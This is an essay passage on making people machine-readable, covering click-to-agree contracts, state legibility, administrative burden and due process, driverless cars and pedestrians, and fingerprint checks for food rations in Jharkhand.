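The law professor Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger go further, and argue that technology can change how people think as well as what they want. In *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), they warn that people risk becoming predictable and even programmable, "like mere cogs in a machine". One of their examples is the click-to-agree contract, in which a website presents pages of terms and a button. The user can't negotiate the terms, reading them would take far longer than the service seems worth, and refusing them means going without the service. Clicking at once is therefore sensible, and it brings an immediate reward. After enough repetitions people do it automatically, as a simple machine gives a fixed response to a stimulus. They then agree to whatever the terms contain, including some they might have rejected if they had read them.

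When nearly everyone gives the same answer, each answer carries little information on average. In information theory, a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly yields one bit per answer. If 99 people in 100 click "agree", the average yield is −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01, or about 0.08 bits. A company that records such near-unanimous consent has learned almost nothing from those clicks about what its users want.

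Software that accepts ordinary speech can produce new habits too, just as forms and buttons can. Frischmann and Selinger give the example of the technology writer Farhad Manjoo, who described his Amazon Echo as "a kind of butler in the sky". They think he probably won't recognise all the ways it trains him to run his household and shop differently.

Frischmann and Selinger complain that the public dismisses claims of dehumanisation as alarmist, so the claims remain untested. That is a good reason to test them, but it isn't evidence that they are true. To show that click-to-agree makes people more machine-like, researchers would need to find that it reduces deliberation elsewhere. People who click through the terms of a music app may still read an employment contract with care, and may have more patience for it because they skipped the app's terms. The harm to consent is easier to establish,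 because a court or company that treats the click as agreement holds people to terms it knows they almost certainly did not read.

### Freedom, knowledge and convenience

Agre thought people kept some freedom within a grammar of action. Carrigan's *How platforms shape the parameters of agency* reproduces a passage from Ben Tarnoff's *Internet for the People* that quotes him on this point. Speakers of English can make endless sentences from a finite vocabulary and grammar, and Agre says that people in a captured activity can likewise carry out an "infinite variety" of sequences from the permitted elements. Tarnoff thinks this sense of freedom helps explain the pleasure of social media, where the permitted actions have to be flexible enough to feel social and structured enough for software to interpret.

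The comparison is right about how many sequences there are, but even an unlimited number of sequences can leave things out. A library book can be checked out and returned any number of times, yet no sequence in the library's grammar records a reader passing it on to her sister. English also differs from a grammar of action because its speakers can change it. Anyone can coin a word, and listeners usually understand a sentence that breaks the rules, but a library patron cannot add an action to the circulation software.

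People who are free to combine the permitted steps can also be tightly controlled. In *From high tech to human tech*, Agre (1995) saw a new form of work discipline in the fashion for replacing company hierarchies with nominally autonomous teams. He called it "the empowerment and measurement regime". A team that can choose its own methods but must account for its numbers every week will drop any method that doesn't improve them.

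On the other hand, an activity does not disappear just because a system cannot record it, and the sister still gets the book. In *Captured!*, Berkers recounts Agre's example of a toll road, where the grammar covers little more than entering, travelling along each stretch and leaving. A driver who gets lost or wanders about pays as if she had driven normally. The operator's ignorance of her reasons does her no harm, and she may well prefer it. The critics' case is weak where a system merely fails to record something, but strong where somebody enforces the grammar so tightly that people cannot do anything else, or where people with power over others consult only the record.

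Much of what people resent about machine-readable systems is inconvenience, like the few seconds it takes to scan a book. An institution can reasonably ask people to accept that in return for a real benefit. But inconvenience adds up, and people can lose knowledge as well as time. If the nurse's 80 minutes come out of her conversations, for example, she may not hear that her patient has stopped cooking.

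Losing knowledge is more serious when nobody still has it. Nguyen's students lose nothing when he sends off their grades, because they keep his comments. The nurse who trained before the tablet arrived still notices how a patient comes to the door. Nurses who have only worked from the form may never learn to notice this, and then nobody will know what field to add. As with the spruce forests, the decline could take a generation to show.

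People can lose freedom without being forbidden to do anything. A reader may decide not to borrow a book about divorce because she doesn't want the loan on record. Value capture is harder to classify as a loss of freedom, because nobody prevents the academic who chases citations from doing deeper work. But he has become less able to judge his work by any other standard, and that is a loss of freedom if he didn't choose the change and can't easily reverse it.

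The nurse may lose some of her professional judgement or only a few seconds, depending on a small detail of the software. If it lets her postpone the pain question until the bandage is off, she can still wait for a better answer. But if the visit counts only when she asks on arrival, she will ask then and enter a 2.

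## The case that refusal, appeal and fallback decide the matter

Supporters of a third view think simplifying people's lives for a record can be good or bad, depending on whether people can refuse, get mistakes corrected, or get the same service another way. This makes details like the timing of the nurse's question central.

Scott came close to this position. In the Cato Unbound essay where he defended local names, he also made a case for official ones. Five towns near Durham, Connecticut, each have a road that residents call the Durham Road. A driver bleeding after a crash on Guilford's needs its official name, Route 77, to tell the ambulance where to come.

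In his reply to critics in Cato Unbound (2010), Scott called legibility a capacity whose moral worth depends on its purpose. He gave the example of France, which replaced the medieval estates with a standard citizen who had equal rights. Scott thought this a great emancipation, but it also let Napoleon conscript those citizens for total war.

### Scott and DeLong

DeLong's *Perhaps. And Sometimes*, in Cato Unbound, gives the details of his example of tenants at the mercy of their landlords. In 542 Justinian forbade landlords to keep his soldiers on their estates as private enforcers. One great landlord of the time, Flavius Apion, had also headed the emperor's bureaucracy. He received a letter from a tenant named Anoup, whose cattle had died and who had borrowed 15 gold coins. Anoup was legally free, but he called himself a slave and begged for mercy. Justinian wanted landlords and tenants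 to deal with each other by contract, but he could not enforce this on estates he knew little about.

DeLong concluded that a state needs to read society to curb bandits and local bosses, but that a state able to do this cannot protect people from its own "fits of ideological terror". One letter is thin evidence, and DeLong admitted that we don't know what Anoup thought. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024), a study of colonial Mexico, found that central rulers who knew little about what they could tax often gave up revenue and control by letting local elites govern for them. Better information made it more attractive to replace those elites with officials. This supports DeLong's view that local bosses hold power when the state can't read society, but it doesn't show that villagers were better off under the officials.

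Scott accepted that local practices can be oppressive, but he and DeLong still differ over markets. In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999), a review of Scott's book, DeLong argued that Scott had largely repeated the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning, that decisions should rest with people on the spot because they have the knowledge. Scott was reluctant to side with Hayek because he thought large companies flatten local life much as states do. He compared them to the pirates who founded early Malay states by seizing a narrow point on a river or strait and charging merchants a toll. The pirates had reason to keep the toll moderate because merchants might otherwise take another route, but a company that has closed off the other routes can charge what it likes. Scott's extreme example is a person in India who sells a kidney to buy food, a choice that is voluntary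 only in the strictest sense.

Timothy B. Lee, a technology policy scholar, put more weight on formal compulsion. In Cato Unbound's *Coordination vs. Coercion* (2010), he pointed out that Internet addresses make computers and blog posts easy to find, but only if their owners want them found. He thought a standard that people adopt only as far as it helps them would be less useful for coercive projects such as tax collection.

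Scott's pirates are a problem for this distinction. Nobody compelled Byrne to deal with Apple, but Apple controls its app store. Scott treated coercion as a matter of degree, and his best example of a standard that involves little coercion was language, which speakers share and can change.

### What legible states do better

If voluntary standards make taxes harder to collect, they also make schools and clinics harder to fund. In *The Art of Counting the Governed* (2013), the political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang used the accuracy of the ages in a census to compare how well different states know their people. They reasoned that people learn their exact ages when the state makes age matter, for instance for voting or school, and issues documents that record it. Where people have little contact with the state, many know their age only roughly and report a round number.

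Demographers can measure this bunching with the Myers index. If everyone reports correctly, each final digit from 0 to 9 should account for about 10 percent of ages, after correcting for populations usually having more young people than old. The index adds up the differences from 10 percent and halves the total. Suppose 20 percent of people report an age ending in 0, another 20 percent report one ending in 5, and each of the other eight digits gets 7.5 percent. The differences total 10 + 10 + (8 × 2.5) = 40, so the index is 20, meaning a fifth of the population would have to report a different final digit to make the distribution even.

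In a 2017 article, Lee and Zhang found that more accurate ages predict more effective tax collection and more public goods, according to *Count me if you can*, a post on the historical political economy blog Broadstreet. Their earlier paper, covering more than 75 countries from 1950 to 2012, also linked accurate ages to a lower risk of civil war, independently of economic conditions.

These are correlations, and causation could run the other way, since a state that already provides good schools will have more citizens who can work out their age. The measure also doesn't distinguish ignorance from refusal. The Broadstreet post on religious minorities in Imperial Russia notes that people may misreport their ages because they don't want officials to have accurate information.

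Information also does little by itself. Okunogbe (2025), in *Becoming Legible to the State*, found that an effort to identify taxpayers paid for itself within a year and still had effects in the fourth, but concluded that taxation needs enforcement as well as legibility. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), which studies the land register Napoleon's government created in France, argues that the effects of such a register may remain local when politics is unstable. Research described in Broadstreet's *State capacity* found that places that had land registers when they became democratic had better public services afterwards. This fits the view that a record is worth more to people who have some control over the government holding it, although places with registers may already have been better run.

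None of this research shows how much information is enough. A country where many people don't know their age probably has a lot to gain from birth certificates, but a welfare office that already has good records may gain nothing by asking for a fifth document.

### Administrative burden

The fifth document does impose a burden. The public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan use "administrative burden" for people's experience of a policy as onerous, and their *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (2025) divides it into three kinds of cost. A woman who has lost her job faces learning costs when she has to find out that a food benefit exists and what it requires. The hours she spends getting payslips from her old employer are compliance costs. If the interview makes her feel like a suspect, that is a psychological cost, and it may stop her from applying again.

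*The Experience of Administrative Burdens in SNAP and Medicaid* (Roll, Despard and Chun, 2025) describes complex rules on eligibility, documents and compliance in American safety-net programmes, including SNAP, the main food benefit, and Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A policy brief from Health Affairs (2020) estimated that 30 to 80 percent of the people eligible for such targeted benefits receive them, compared with almost 100 percent for Social Security, the public pension. Administrative burden probably explains only part of this gap. Nearly everyone has heard of Social Security, and a pension that lasts for life is worth more effort to claim than a small benefit that lasts a few months.

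Still, the pension shows how a government can get information without making the applicant supply it. Employers report a worker's wages to the government throughout her career, so she doesn't have to reconstruct them when she retires. Herd and Moynihan (2020), in *Administrative burdens in the time of Covid-19*, recommend shifting burdens from individuals to the government in this way. The worker is more legible than if she brought her own payslips, and she has less to do. People who object to legibility as such would have to count her greater legibility as a loss. On the view that terms matter most, the arrangement is a good one as long as she can see and correct the wage record.

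### Notice, reasons and a hearing

In 1970 the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their benefits. The law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation was weakening such protections. Software could end a benefit without any explanation, and it was hard for the recipient to prepare for a hearing when she didn't know which fact or rule to dispute. Programmers also changed policy by accident when they translated it into code. Citron reported that Colorado's benefits system had contained more than 900 incorrect rules.

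She proposed that automated systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that the agency could give real reasons in its notice. She also wanted hearing officers to explain how much they had relied on the computer, because people tend to trust a machine's answer even when they have reason to doubt it.

American courts decide how much procedure is due partly by weighing its cost against the errors it would prevent. Suppose that wrongly losing a benefit costs a family $2,000, a hearing costs $300, and one hearing in ten reverses the decision. The average hearing then prevents 0.1 × $2,000 = $200 of harm, so it appears not to be worth the $300. But if a faulty line of code has cut off 500 families, a single hearing that exposes it could prevent $1 million of harm, provided the agency repairs the code and reopens the other 499 cases. If the agency only restores the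 benefit to the family that complained, the code remains faulty.

### Making the institution readable

A hearing lets one person question one decision, but some legal scholars want the whole institution to be understandable to the people it reads. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) calls this "scrutability" and defines it as roughly the inverse of Scott's legibility. Outsiders should be able to understand the reasons, evidence and assumptions behind a decision and identify who is responsible for it, neither of which Byrne could do with Apple.

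Caputo thinks American law has tried to achieve this mainly through paperwork. In 1913 the Supreme Court held that judges could review the record of the federal railway regulator's proceedings, though not its substantive conclusions. Courts could then make agencies give reasons but could not ensure that the reasons were good, and the required records grew over the following century. A recent revision that changed one number in the US limit on fine particles in the air took three years, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. Anyone who wants to oversee such a decision has to get through all of it, so transparency creates its own burdens of learning and compliance.

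Caputo thinks AI could lower those costs by translating technical material and letting courts, legislators and the public query a huge record cheaply. But agencies are adopting AI themselves. The federal government's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo therefore proposes that each agency keep a dossier on the purpose, testing, monitoring and versions of every AI system it uses in an administrative action. An update that in effect amends the rule the system applies would require a new legal process. Judges would defer to an agency for having audited its AI against set standards, rather than for its expertise.

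Caputo admits that AI may not develop in the way this plan needs, that politics may prevent its adoption, and that agencies and courts may implement it badly. Each use would need its own testing, monitoring and legal safeguards. The hope that judges could one day verify the substance of a decision, instead of checking its paperwork, is even more speculative. An audit might show that a system is right 98 percent of the time. That would be useful to a judge, but a woman whose claim failed still wouldn't know whether she was in the other 2 percent. She would need the reasons for the decision in her own case, which is what Citron asked for. Caputo's proposals also concern public agencies, so they would not have helped Byrne.

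### Four questions

Taken together, these arguments suggest four questions to ask about any demand that people make themselves machine-readable:

- Can a person refuse, and what does refusing cost?
- Is there a fallback, meaning another way to get the service when the standard route fails or a person declines it?
- Can someone find an error and reverse it, and who has the power to do so?
- Who gains from the simplification, and who pays for it?

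The answers affect one another. A right to refuse is of little use without a fallback, as the merchants facing a Malay toll would have known. Who gains can also be unexpected. Wei and Zhu found that US counties that are more visible in public data win more of the federal grants awarded by competition, while visibility makes no difference to grants allocated by formula. If total funding is fixed, a county that improves its data gains partly at the expense of counties that can't afford to do the same.

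Byrne fared badly on all four. He could refuse Apple's terms only by giving up its app store, he had no other way in, only Apple could correct the match, and the screening that harmed him protected others. The Irish patient could complain to a regulator, and the simplification served his own treatment. But neither refusal nor appeal helps with a loss that nobody notices, such as a skill that newer nurses never learned.

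### Rights that go unused

People can formally have every one of these protections and get little from them. An appeal imposes the same learning, compliance and psychological burdens as the original application, so a person who lost a benefit because she couldn't manage the paperwork is unlikely to manage the appeal. *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality* (Herd and Moynihan, 2023) found that burdens in the American safety net had fallen on average over about 30 years but had become more unequally distributed. A procedure that most people find easy may therefore still be too hard for those with the most at stake.

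When people don't use their rights, the institution also gets a misleading picture of its errors. Suppose an office refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. If one in ten of the people wrongly refused appeals and wins, the office corrects 100 mistakes and leaves 900. Its managers see 100 successful appeals and may conclude that their error rate is 1 percent, when it is 10 percent. If they rechecked 200 refusals chosen at random, they would find about 20 mistakes, including some affecting people who would never have appealed. So a low number of appeals is poor evidence that a system works, and an institution that wants to know has to check its own decisions for errors.

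A fallback can fail in a similar way. A bank might let customers refuse a face scan and prove their identity at a branch instead. If the nearest branch is two hours away by bus and closes at weekends, a worker on an hourly wage may lose a day's pay by refusing. She will probably accept the scan, even though the bank can truthfully call it optional.

Fallbacks also tend to get worse as the standard route improves. A staffed counter that costs £200,000 a year costs £10 a visit when 20,000 people use it. If a good website draws away all but 1,000 of them, each visit costs £200, and a manager looking for savings will want to cut the counter's hours or close it. Most of the remaining visitors will be people who couldn't use the website, and they will have the hardest time objecting.

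## Whether driverless cars need predictable pedestrians

A bank customer who can't use the website can take the bus to a branch, but a pedestrian can avoid driverless cars only by staying off the streets they use. She also has no agreement with the company that runs them. If the cars are safe only when people cross at marked places, either she has to cross there, even if she never rides in one, or the company has to improve the cars until they can cope with people who cross elsewhere. Several well-known researchers argued about this in 2018, and driverless cars have since covered enough miles to test some of their claims.

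### "Lawful and considerate"

In March 2018 an experimental Uber car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road at night, outside a crosswalk. A few months later a reporter from The Verge asked Andrew Ng, whose venture fund had invested in the self-driving start-up Drive.AI, whether the cars could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick. The roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes the exchange in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*. Ng thought many companies' cars could handle a pogo stick in a crosswalk, but said bouncing on one in the middle of a highway would be dangerous. He wanted to work with the government to ask people "to be lawful and considerate" rather than build AI for that case.

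Ng made the same request in the Los Angeles Times, which interpreted it as asking people not to jaywalk. Crosswalks help because their markings and lights make the software more likely to identify a person. He added that people have always adapted to new kinds of transport. They learned not to stand in front of trains and to drive carefully near school buses because small children may dart into the road.

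The railway comparison is weaker than it looks. A loaded freight train can take more than a mile to stop and can't swerve, so people have to keep clear of it however well it is designed. People also lose little by staying off the narrow strip of land a train uses, whereas cars use nearly every street. The school bus is an even worse precedent for Ng, because drivers have to adapt to the unpredictable children around it.

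Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who studies human and artificial intelligence, told the newspaper that Ng was "just redefining the goal posts". He said that if self-driving vehicles are safe only when completely separated from people, we already have them, and they are called trains. Brooks made a similar point about driverless airport trains, which run behind glass walls so passengers cannot reach the track.

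Brooks also asked why, if everyone's behaviour could be changed, nobody had started with drunk drivers, since that would save thousands of lives at once without any new cars. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks it's easy to get people to change, though campaigns and laws do change behaviour over decades. Maya Pindeus, whose start-up models pedestrian behaviour, pointed to the road-safety campaigns that Germany began in the 1960s. Pedestrian deaths there fell from more than 6,000 in 1970 to fewer than 500 in 2016. But cars, speed limits and emergency medicine also improved over those years, so we can't tell from the figures how much the campaigns contributed.

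Brooks objected most sharply to asking bystanders to learn how driverless cars work. A company can expect that of its customers, but most bystanders are not customers.

The Arizona crash supports Ng less than it first appears to. The woman would probably have lived if she had used a crosswalk. But investigators said in a preliminary report that the car's sensors had detected her and that its software had ignored the detection as a probable false alarm. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Uber's designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The car therefore needed predictable pedestrians, but Uber tested it on a public road, where people had not agreed to behave predictably.

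Uber and Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, both told the Los Angeles Times that they aimed to handle the world as it is. The blog post *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure* calls this the "first law of robocars" and argues that a car that needs altered roads can drive only where they exist, and that cities and habits change much more slowly than software. The post also points out that an earlier essay by Ng had asked for fairly modest changes. Ng wanted road crews to log their work before starting it and police to have a more reliable way of giving commands to cars, and both requests looked more important in 2026.

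### How jaywalking became an offence

Ng was asking people to obey a law that was itself introduced to accommodate cars. The historian Peter Norton told the Los Angeles Times that jaywalking became a crime in most of the United States only because car manufacturers lobbied hard to outlaw it in the early 1920s, largely to head off strict speed limits and other rules that might have hurt sales.

Before cars took over the streets, people walked, traded and played in them, and many city residents blamed drivers for the rising number of deaths. In 1923 more than 40,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law requiring every car to have a device that limited it to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motorists fought the proposal, and voters rejected it. The word "jaywalker" helped shift the blame to pedestrians. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so calling someone a jaywalker for crossing in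 the old way implied that they didn't know how to behave in a city.

This history shows that a government can retrain pedestrians to suit a new technology, but not that it should. Crossing at a light does protect pedestrians once cars are fast, but Cincinnati was voting on whether cars should be fast. Slower cars would have meant longer trips for drivers and fewer sales for manufacturers. The jaywalking laws instead put the burden on people who walked, and most of their descendants now think of this arrangement as common sense, much as Filipinos came to think of their assigned surnames as their own.

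In an earlier essay, Brooks described how people still cross anywhere on the residential streets near his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the rules are looser. They often step partly off the kerb, let the next car pass and expect the one behind it to stop. Before walking in front of a car, they look for a sign that the driver has seen them. In nearby Central Square, a steady stream of pedestrians can trap a car in a side street, but people who notice a patient driver will hold back and wave the car through.

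Pedestrians and drivers negotiate in this way all day by rules nobody has written down, which is a good example of metis. If everyone crossed only at marked places on a signal, both cars and people would need less metis. Pedestrians would lose some time and some freedom to take shorter routes. They would also lose the standing Brooks thought his neighbours had as the equals of drivers.

### Road beacons

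A pedestrian could carry a device that makes her easier to detect, without changing how she crosses. A road beacon, which can be a small transmitter or a phone, works out its position from satellites and broadcasts it several times a second, along with its speed and direction. A nearby vehicle with a receiver projects its own path and the pedestrian's, and warns the driver or brakes if the two are about to collide.

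Beacons are most useful at blind corners. Suppose a car is travelling at 13 metres a second, about 30 miles an hour, and is 39 metres from a junction. A cyclist doing 5 metres a second is 15 metres from the same junction on the side street, behind a building. Both will arrive in three seconds. At that speed a car with an alert driver needs about 23 metres to stop, so a warning now leaves 16 metres to spare. If the driver can't see the cyclist until the car is 15 metres from the junction, the car can't stop in time. The car's cameras can't see through the building either.

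However, a beacon helps only when one party carries it and the other can receive its signal. If 40 percent of cyclists have beacons and 30 percent of cars have receivers, and the two are unrelated, the system covers 0.4 × 0.3 = 12 percent of encounters. People without beacons may even be worse off. Suppose a town has 100 injuries a year, 50 of them to people who then get beacons. Injuries in that group fall from 50 to 30, but drivers come to rely on the warnings and pay less attention, so injuries among everyone else rise from 50 to 60. Total injuries fall by 10, but children, visitors and people who can't afford the device become less safe.

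Once beacons are common, blame could also shift to people who don't carry them. An insurer may ask an injured cyclist why she didn't have one. If she does carry one, broadcasting her position can reveal where she goes. Changing the beacon's identifier every few minutes makes tracking harder, but someone with enough receivers may still be able to link the identifiers to each other.

Accuracy is a more basic problem. A phone's position is often wrong by about five metres, and by more among tall buildings, which reflect the satellite signals. A woman waiting two metres back from the kerb may appear to be standing in the road. A car that brakes for every such report will keep stopping when the road is clear, but if its designers filter out doubtful reports, it may ignore someone who is in the road, as Uber's software did.

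In November 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission adopted rules for the radio band that such messages use, but the rules don't require anyone to carry a transmitter, and beacons were still optional in 2026. Waymo's cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to look for pedestrians, including those who aren't carrying any device.

### Waymo's safety record

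Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The gap is proportionally wider for crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's cars had 7 of these, and human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance.

Seven is a small count, so if Waymo repeated the exercise with the same underlying rate, it might easily get 4 or 11 by chance. A standard 95 percent interval for a count of 7 runs from about 3 to 14, so the reduction for pedestrians is probably between 85 and 97 percent, if the human figure of 93 is right.

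That figure is harder to check. Waymo starts with crashes reported to the police, weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out freeways. It then raises the injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that, on a federal estimate, are not reported to the police. The adjustment is reasonable, because Waymo has to report even minor crashes and other drivers often don't. But it overstates the reduction if the estimate is too high for these cities. Without the adjustment, the human rate would fall to about 2.56 and the reduction to about 74 percent.

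The comparison is with all human drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars, so it is an easier standard than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo's cars have driven too few miles to support firm conclusions about deaths, and none of its cities gets much snow. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that the software keeps changing, so many of the recorded miles were driven by versions no longer in use. He also noted that remote staff step in when the cars get into difficulty.

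An outside study reached broadly the same result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, than with human drivers. Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent below it in San Francisco. Nobody could do the same calculation for other companies, because federal rules make them report crashes but not mileage.

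### Whether pedestrians had to change

No city made pedestrians behave differently to get these results. California, where Waymo drove 55 percent of its miles, had relaxed its jaywalking law. Since January 2023, police there can stop a jaywalker only if the person is in immediate danger of being hit. So Ng was wrong if he meant that driverless cars could not become safe in cities until pedestrians obeyed the law more. Brooks was too pessimistic about the cars. He expected driverless ride-hailing to begin only where people already obeyed walk signals, and he feared that the cars might be stuck for hours at busy crossings.

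But pedestrians may have changed their behaviour without anyone making them. Waymo's figures count injuries, so they don't include a pedestrian who waits on the kerb because she doesn't trust an empty car. If people in San Francisco had become more careful around all cars, human drivers would have hit fewer of them too, and the gap between Waymo and human drivers would not have widened. The comparison can't rule out that people are more careful only around Waymo's cars, which are easy to recognise.

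People might equally have become bolder. In 2018, pranksters were already repeatedly stepping in front of Waymo's cars to make them stop. If many people do this, the 93 percent reduction understates how well the cars avoid pedestrians.

A company could also end up disciplining pedestrians without any new law. The cars record what happens around them, and *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure* describes a scenario in which annoyed passengers email the footage to the police, who use face recognition to find the worst offenders and send them 50 tickets at once. Pedestrians could then cross where they liked only in front of vehicles that weren't filming them, and the post acknowledges that the result could be streets that belong only to cars.

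### The freeway ban

Waymo's worst trouble in 2026 came on freeways, which have hardly any pedestrians. On November 5 three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day the California Highway Patrol was clearing debris from Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers slow or stop the traffic behind their patrol cars until the road is safe. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes video of a Waymo edging towards a gap near the patrol cars and hesitating. Officers closed the gap, and the car went back into line.

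On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo replied that the recent construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. Later that month it recalled all 4,488 of its cars for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police used hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

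The ban doesn't contradict the 82 percent, which covers only surface streets, but it does show that crash counts can miss incidents such as a car driving through a work zone without hitting anyone. Even if 15 such incidents had injured no one, the true chance of an injury each time could still be as high as 18 percent, because at that rate 15 in a row without an injury would happen about one time in 20.

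The traffic break is the more revealing of the two incidents. A car could have gone through the gap, but the other drivers stayed where they were because they understood what the officers were doing. A person who has never seen a traffic break can usually work it out, because she knows that police don't spread their cars across a freeway without a reason. Officers count on this when they invent a signal on the spot for a situation that no manual describes, and strangers will follow it.

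Standard signals would not have prevented every failure. Waymo had already recalled its cars in June after some drove past ramp-closure signs into work zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Those signs were about as easy for a machine to read as anything on the road. Waymo made changes and restarted freeway rides, but the same kind of failure happened again in November.

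Rules that California adopted in April 2026 provide a more formal signal. Local emergency officials can now send the manufacturers a temporary "do not enter" zone, the Sierra Daily News reported. Cars inside the zone must leave, and others must stay out. This should work well for a fire or gas leak that closes several blocks for hours, but it is less useful to an officer who has to stop four lanes of traffic immediately because a ladder has fallen off a truck.

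Ng's earlier requests look sensible in this light. Logging a closure on a phone takes a road crew a minute or two, and human drivers benefit if the closure also shows up in their maps. But crews forget and phones lose signal, and a worker should not be in danger because somebody didn't open an app. The same applies to beacons. It is reasonable to ask for extra signals only if the car is already safe without them and they make it safer.

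California put the burden on Waymo, whose cars can return to the freeways once the company shows that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The highway patrol and road crews don't have to change how they work in the meantime. This is close to the confinement Robbins proposed, since the state has limited where the cars may go until they can handle these hazards.

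### What a study of pedestrians would measure

On city streets, engineers have made driverless cars much safer for pedestrians than human drivers, without any law requiring pedestrians to be more predictable. Nobody yet knows whether pedestrians have adapted to the cars on their own. Researchers could find out by filming the same crossings before and after the cars arrive, along with similar crossings in a city without driverless cars. They would record how long people wait, how large a gap in traffic they accept, how often they cross between junctions, and how often they start to cross and turn back.

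Suppose the average wait rises from 6 seconds to 9 where the cars operate, and from 6 to 7 in the comparison city. If the two cities would otherwise have changed in the same way, the cars would account for about 2 seconds of the increase. At a junction with 10,000 crossings a day, that adds up to more than five and a half hours of extra waiting daily, which would not appear in a safety report.

The researchers would also need to separate pedestrians' distrust of an empty car from their reaction to how it drives. They could send the same vehicle through the same crossing with its driver sometimes visible and sometimes hidden. Stanford researchers did something similar in 2015, hiding the driver in a car seat costume. Because cameras can't film people who have stopped going out, the researchers would also have to visit older and disabled residents and ask whether they still walk where they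 used to.

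## Who gained and who was cut off when welfare was standardised

If a government tightens its identity checks and its welfare spending falls, the saving may have come from stopping theft or from denying benefits to hungry families. The accounts look the same in both cases. Leakage is the part of a benefit that the government pays for but the people entitled to it never receive. An exclusion error occurs when an office denies a benefit to someone who is entitled to it. Measuring how much of each there is requires visiting the families as well as reading the accounts.

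*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studies what happened when Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, began to require fingerprints for subsidised food.

### Food rations in Jharkhand

India's Public Distribution System is the country's largest welfare programme and costs about 1 percent of GDP. Each member of an eligible household may buy 5 kilograms of grain a month from a licensed dealer at 80 to 90 percent below the market price. A dealer can profit by selling the grain at full price on the open market and telling his customers that it never came. By one estimate, 42 percent of the grain was diverted nationally in 2011–12.

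The government's remedy was Aadhaar, a 12-digit identity number linked to a person's fingerprints, irises and photograph. More than 1.2 billion people had one by 2019. In August 2016 Jharkhand began giving dealers machines with fingerprint scanners. A family had to link at least one member's Aadhaar number to its ration card, and a member with a linked number had to scan a finger at every purchase. After three failed scans, the customer could ask for a one-time password by phone.

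The researchers worked with the state to randomly divide 132 sub-districts into 87 that received the machines early and a control group of 45 that received them some months later. Any systematic difference between the groups in the meantime was probably due to the machines. The average sub-district had 73 shops and 96,000 people, large enough to reveal side effects such as a change in local grain prices. The researchers compared the government's records of what it sent to the shops with what about 3,800 households told surveyors they had received.

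In Jharkhand's control areas in early 2017, the government sent goods worth 579 rupees per ration card each month, and households received 463 rupees' worth. The missing 116 rupees, or 20 percent, was leakage. Most of it came from the 15 percent of households that received nothing in a given month, and nearly all the households that never collected anything said they wanted their grain. Officials often blamed such losses on "ghosts", invented households whose rations a dealer can pocket. Fingerprint checks are good at catching ghosts, but Muralidharan and colleagues found that ghosts held at most 3 percent of the cards.

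### The fingerprint check on its own

The check did not reduce leakage. The state still sent each shop enough grain for all its registered families, whatever the machine had recorded, so a dealer with grain left over could sell it as before. The best estimate is that leakage rose slightly, and a fall of more than 1.7 percent of the value sent is unlikely.

The average monthly cost to a household of collecting food, in fares and lost time, rose from 41 rupees to 48. Wasted trips to the shop doubled to about one every four months.

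The share of households that received nothing in a given month also rose, by 2.4 percentage points. Muralidharan and colleagues scale this up to nearly 300,000 people, but the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 1.4 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from just below zero to about 5. The evidence is much firmer for the 23 percent of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their card when the study began. Their chance of receiving nothing rose by 10 points, with an interval of roughly 5 to 15. These households were poorer and less educated than the rest. Results were no worse in villages with a weak phone signal, where critics had feared the machines would fail. The main obstacle was paperwork that families had to complete before they could use the scanner.

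Some families lost their ration cards. Between October 2016 and May 2018 the state cancelled about 6 percent of the cards in the study districts, mostly ones without an Aadhaar link, and announced that they were fake. The Wire reported that only 26 of the 213 cancelled cards in the researchers' sample were fake, and that the other 88 percent belonged to real households. Santoshi Kumari, who was 11, died in September 2017 after her family lost its rations. The government blamed malaria, while activists and neighbours said she had been asking for rice and there was none in the house. The state's food minister confirmed that officials had cancelled the family's card because it had no Aadhaar link.

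### Counting the grain

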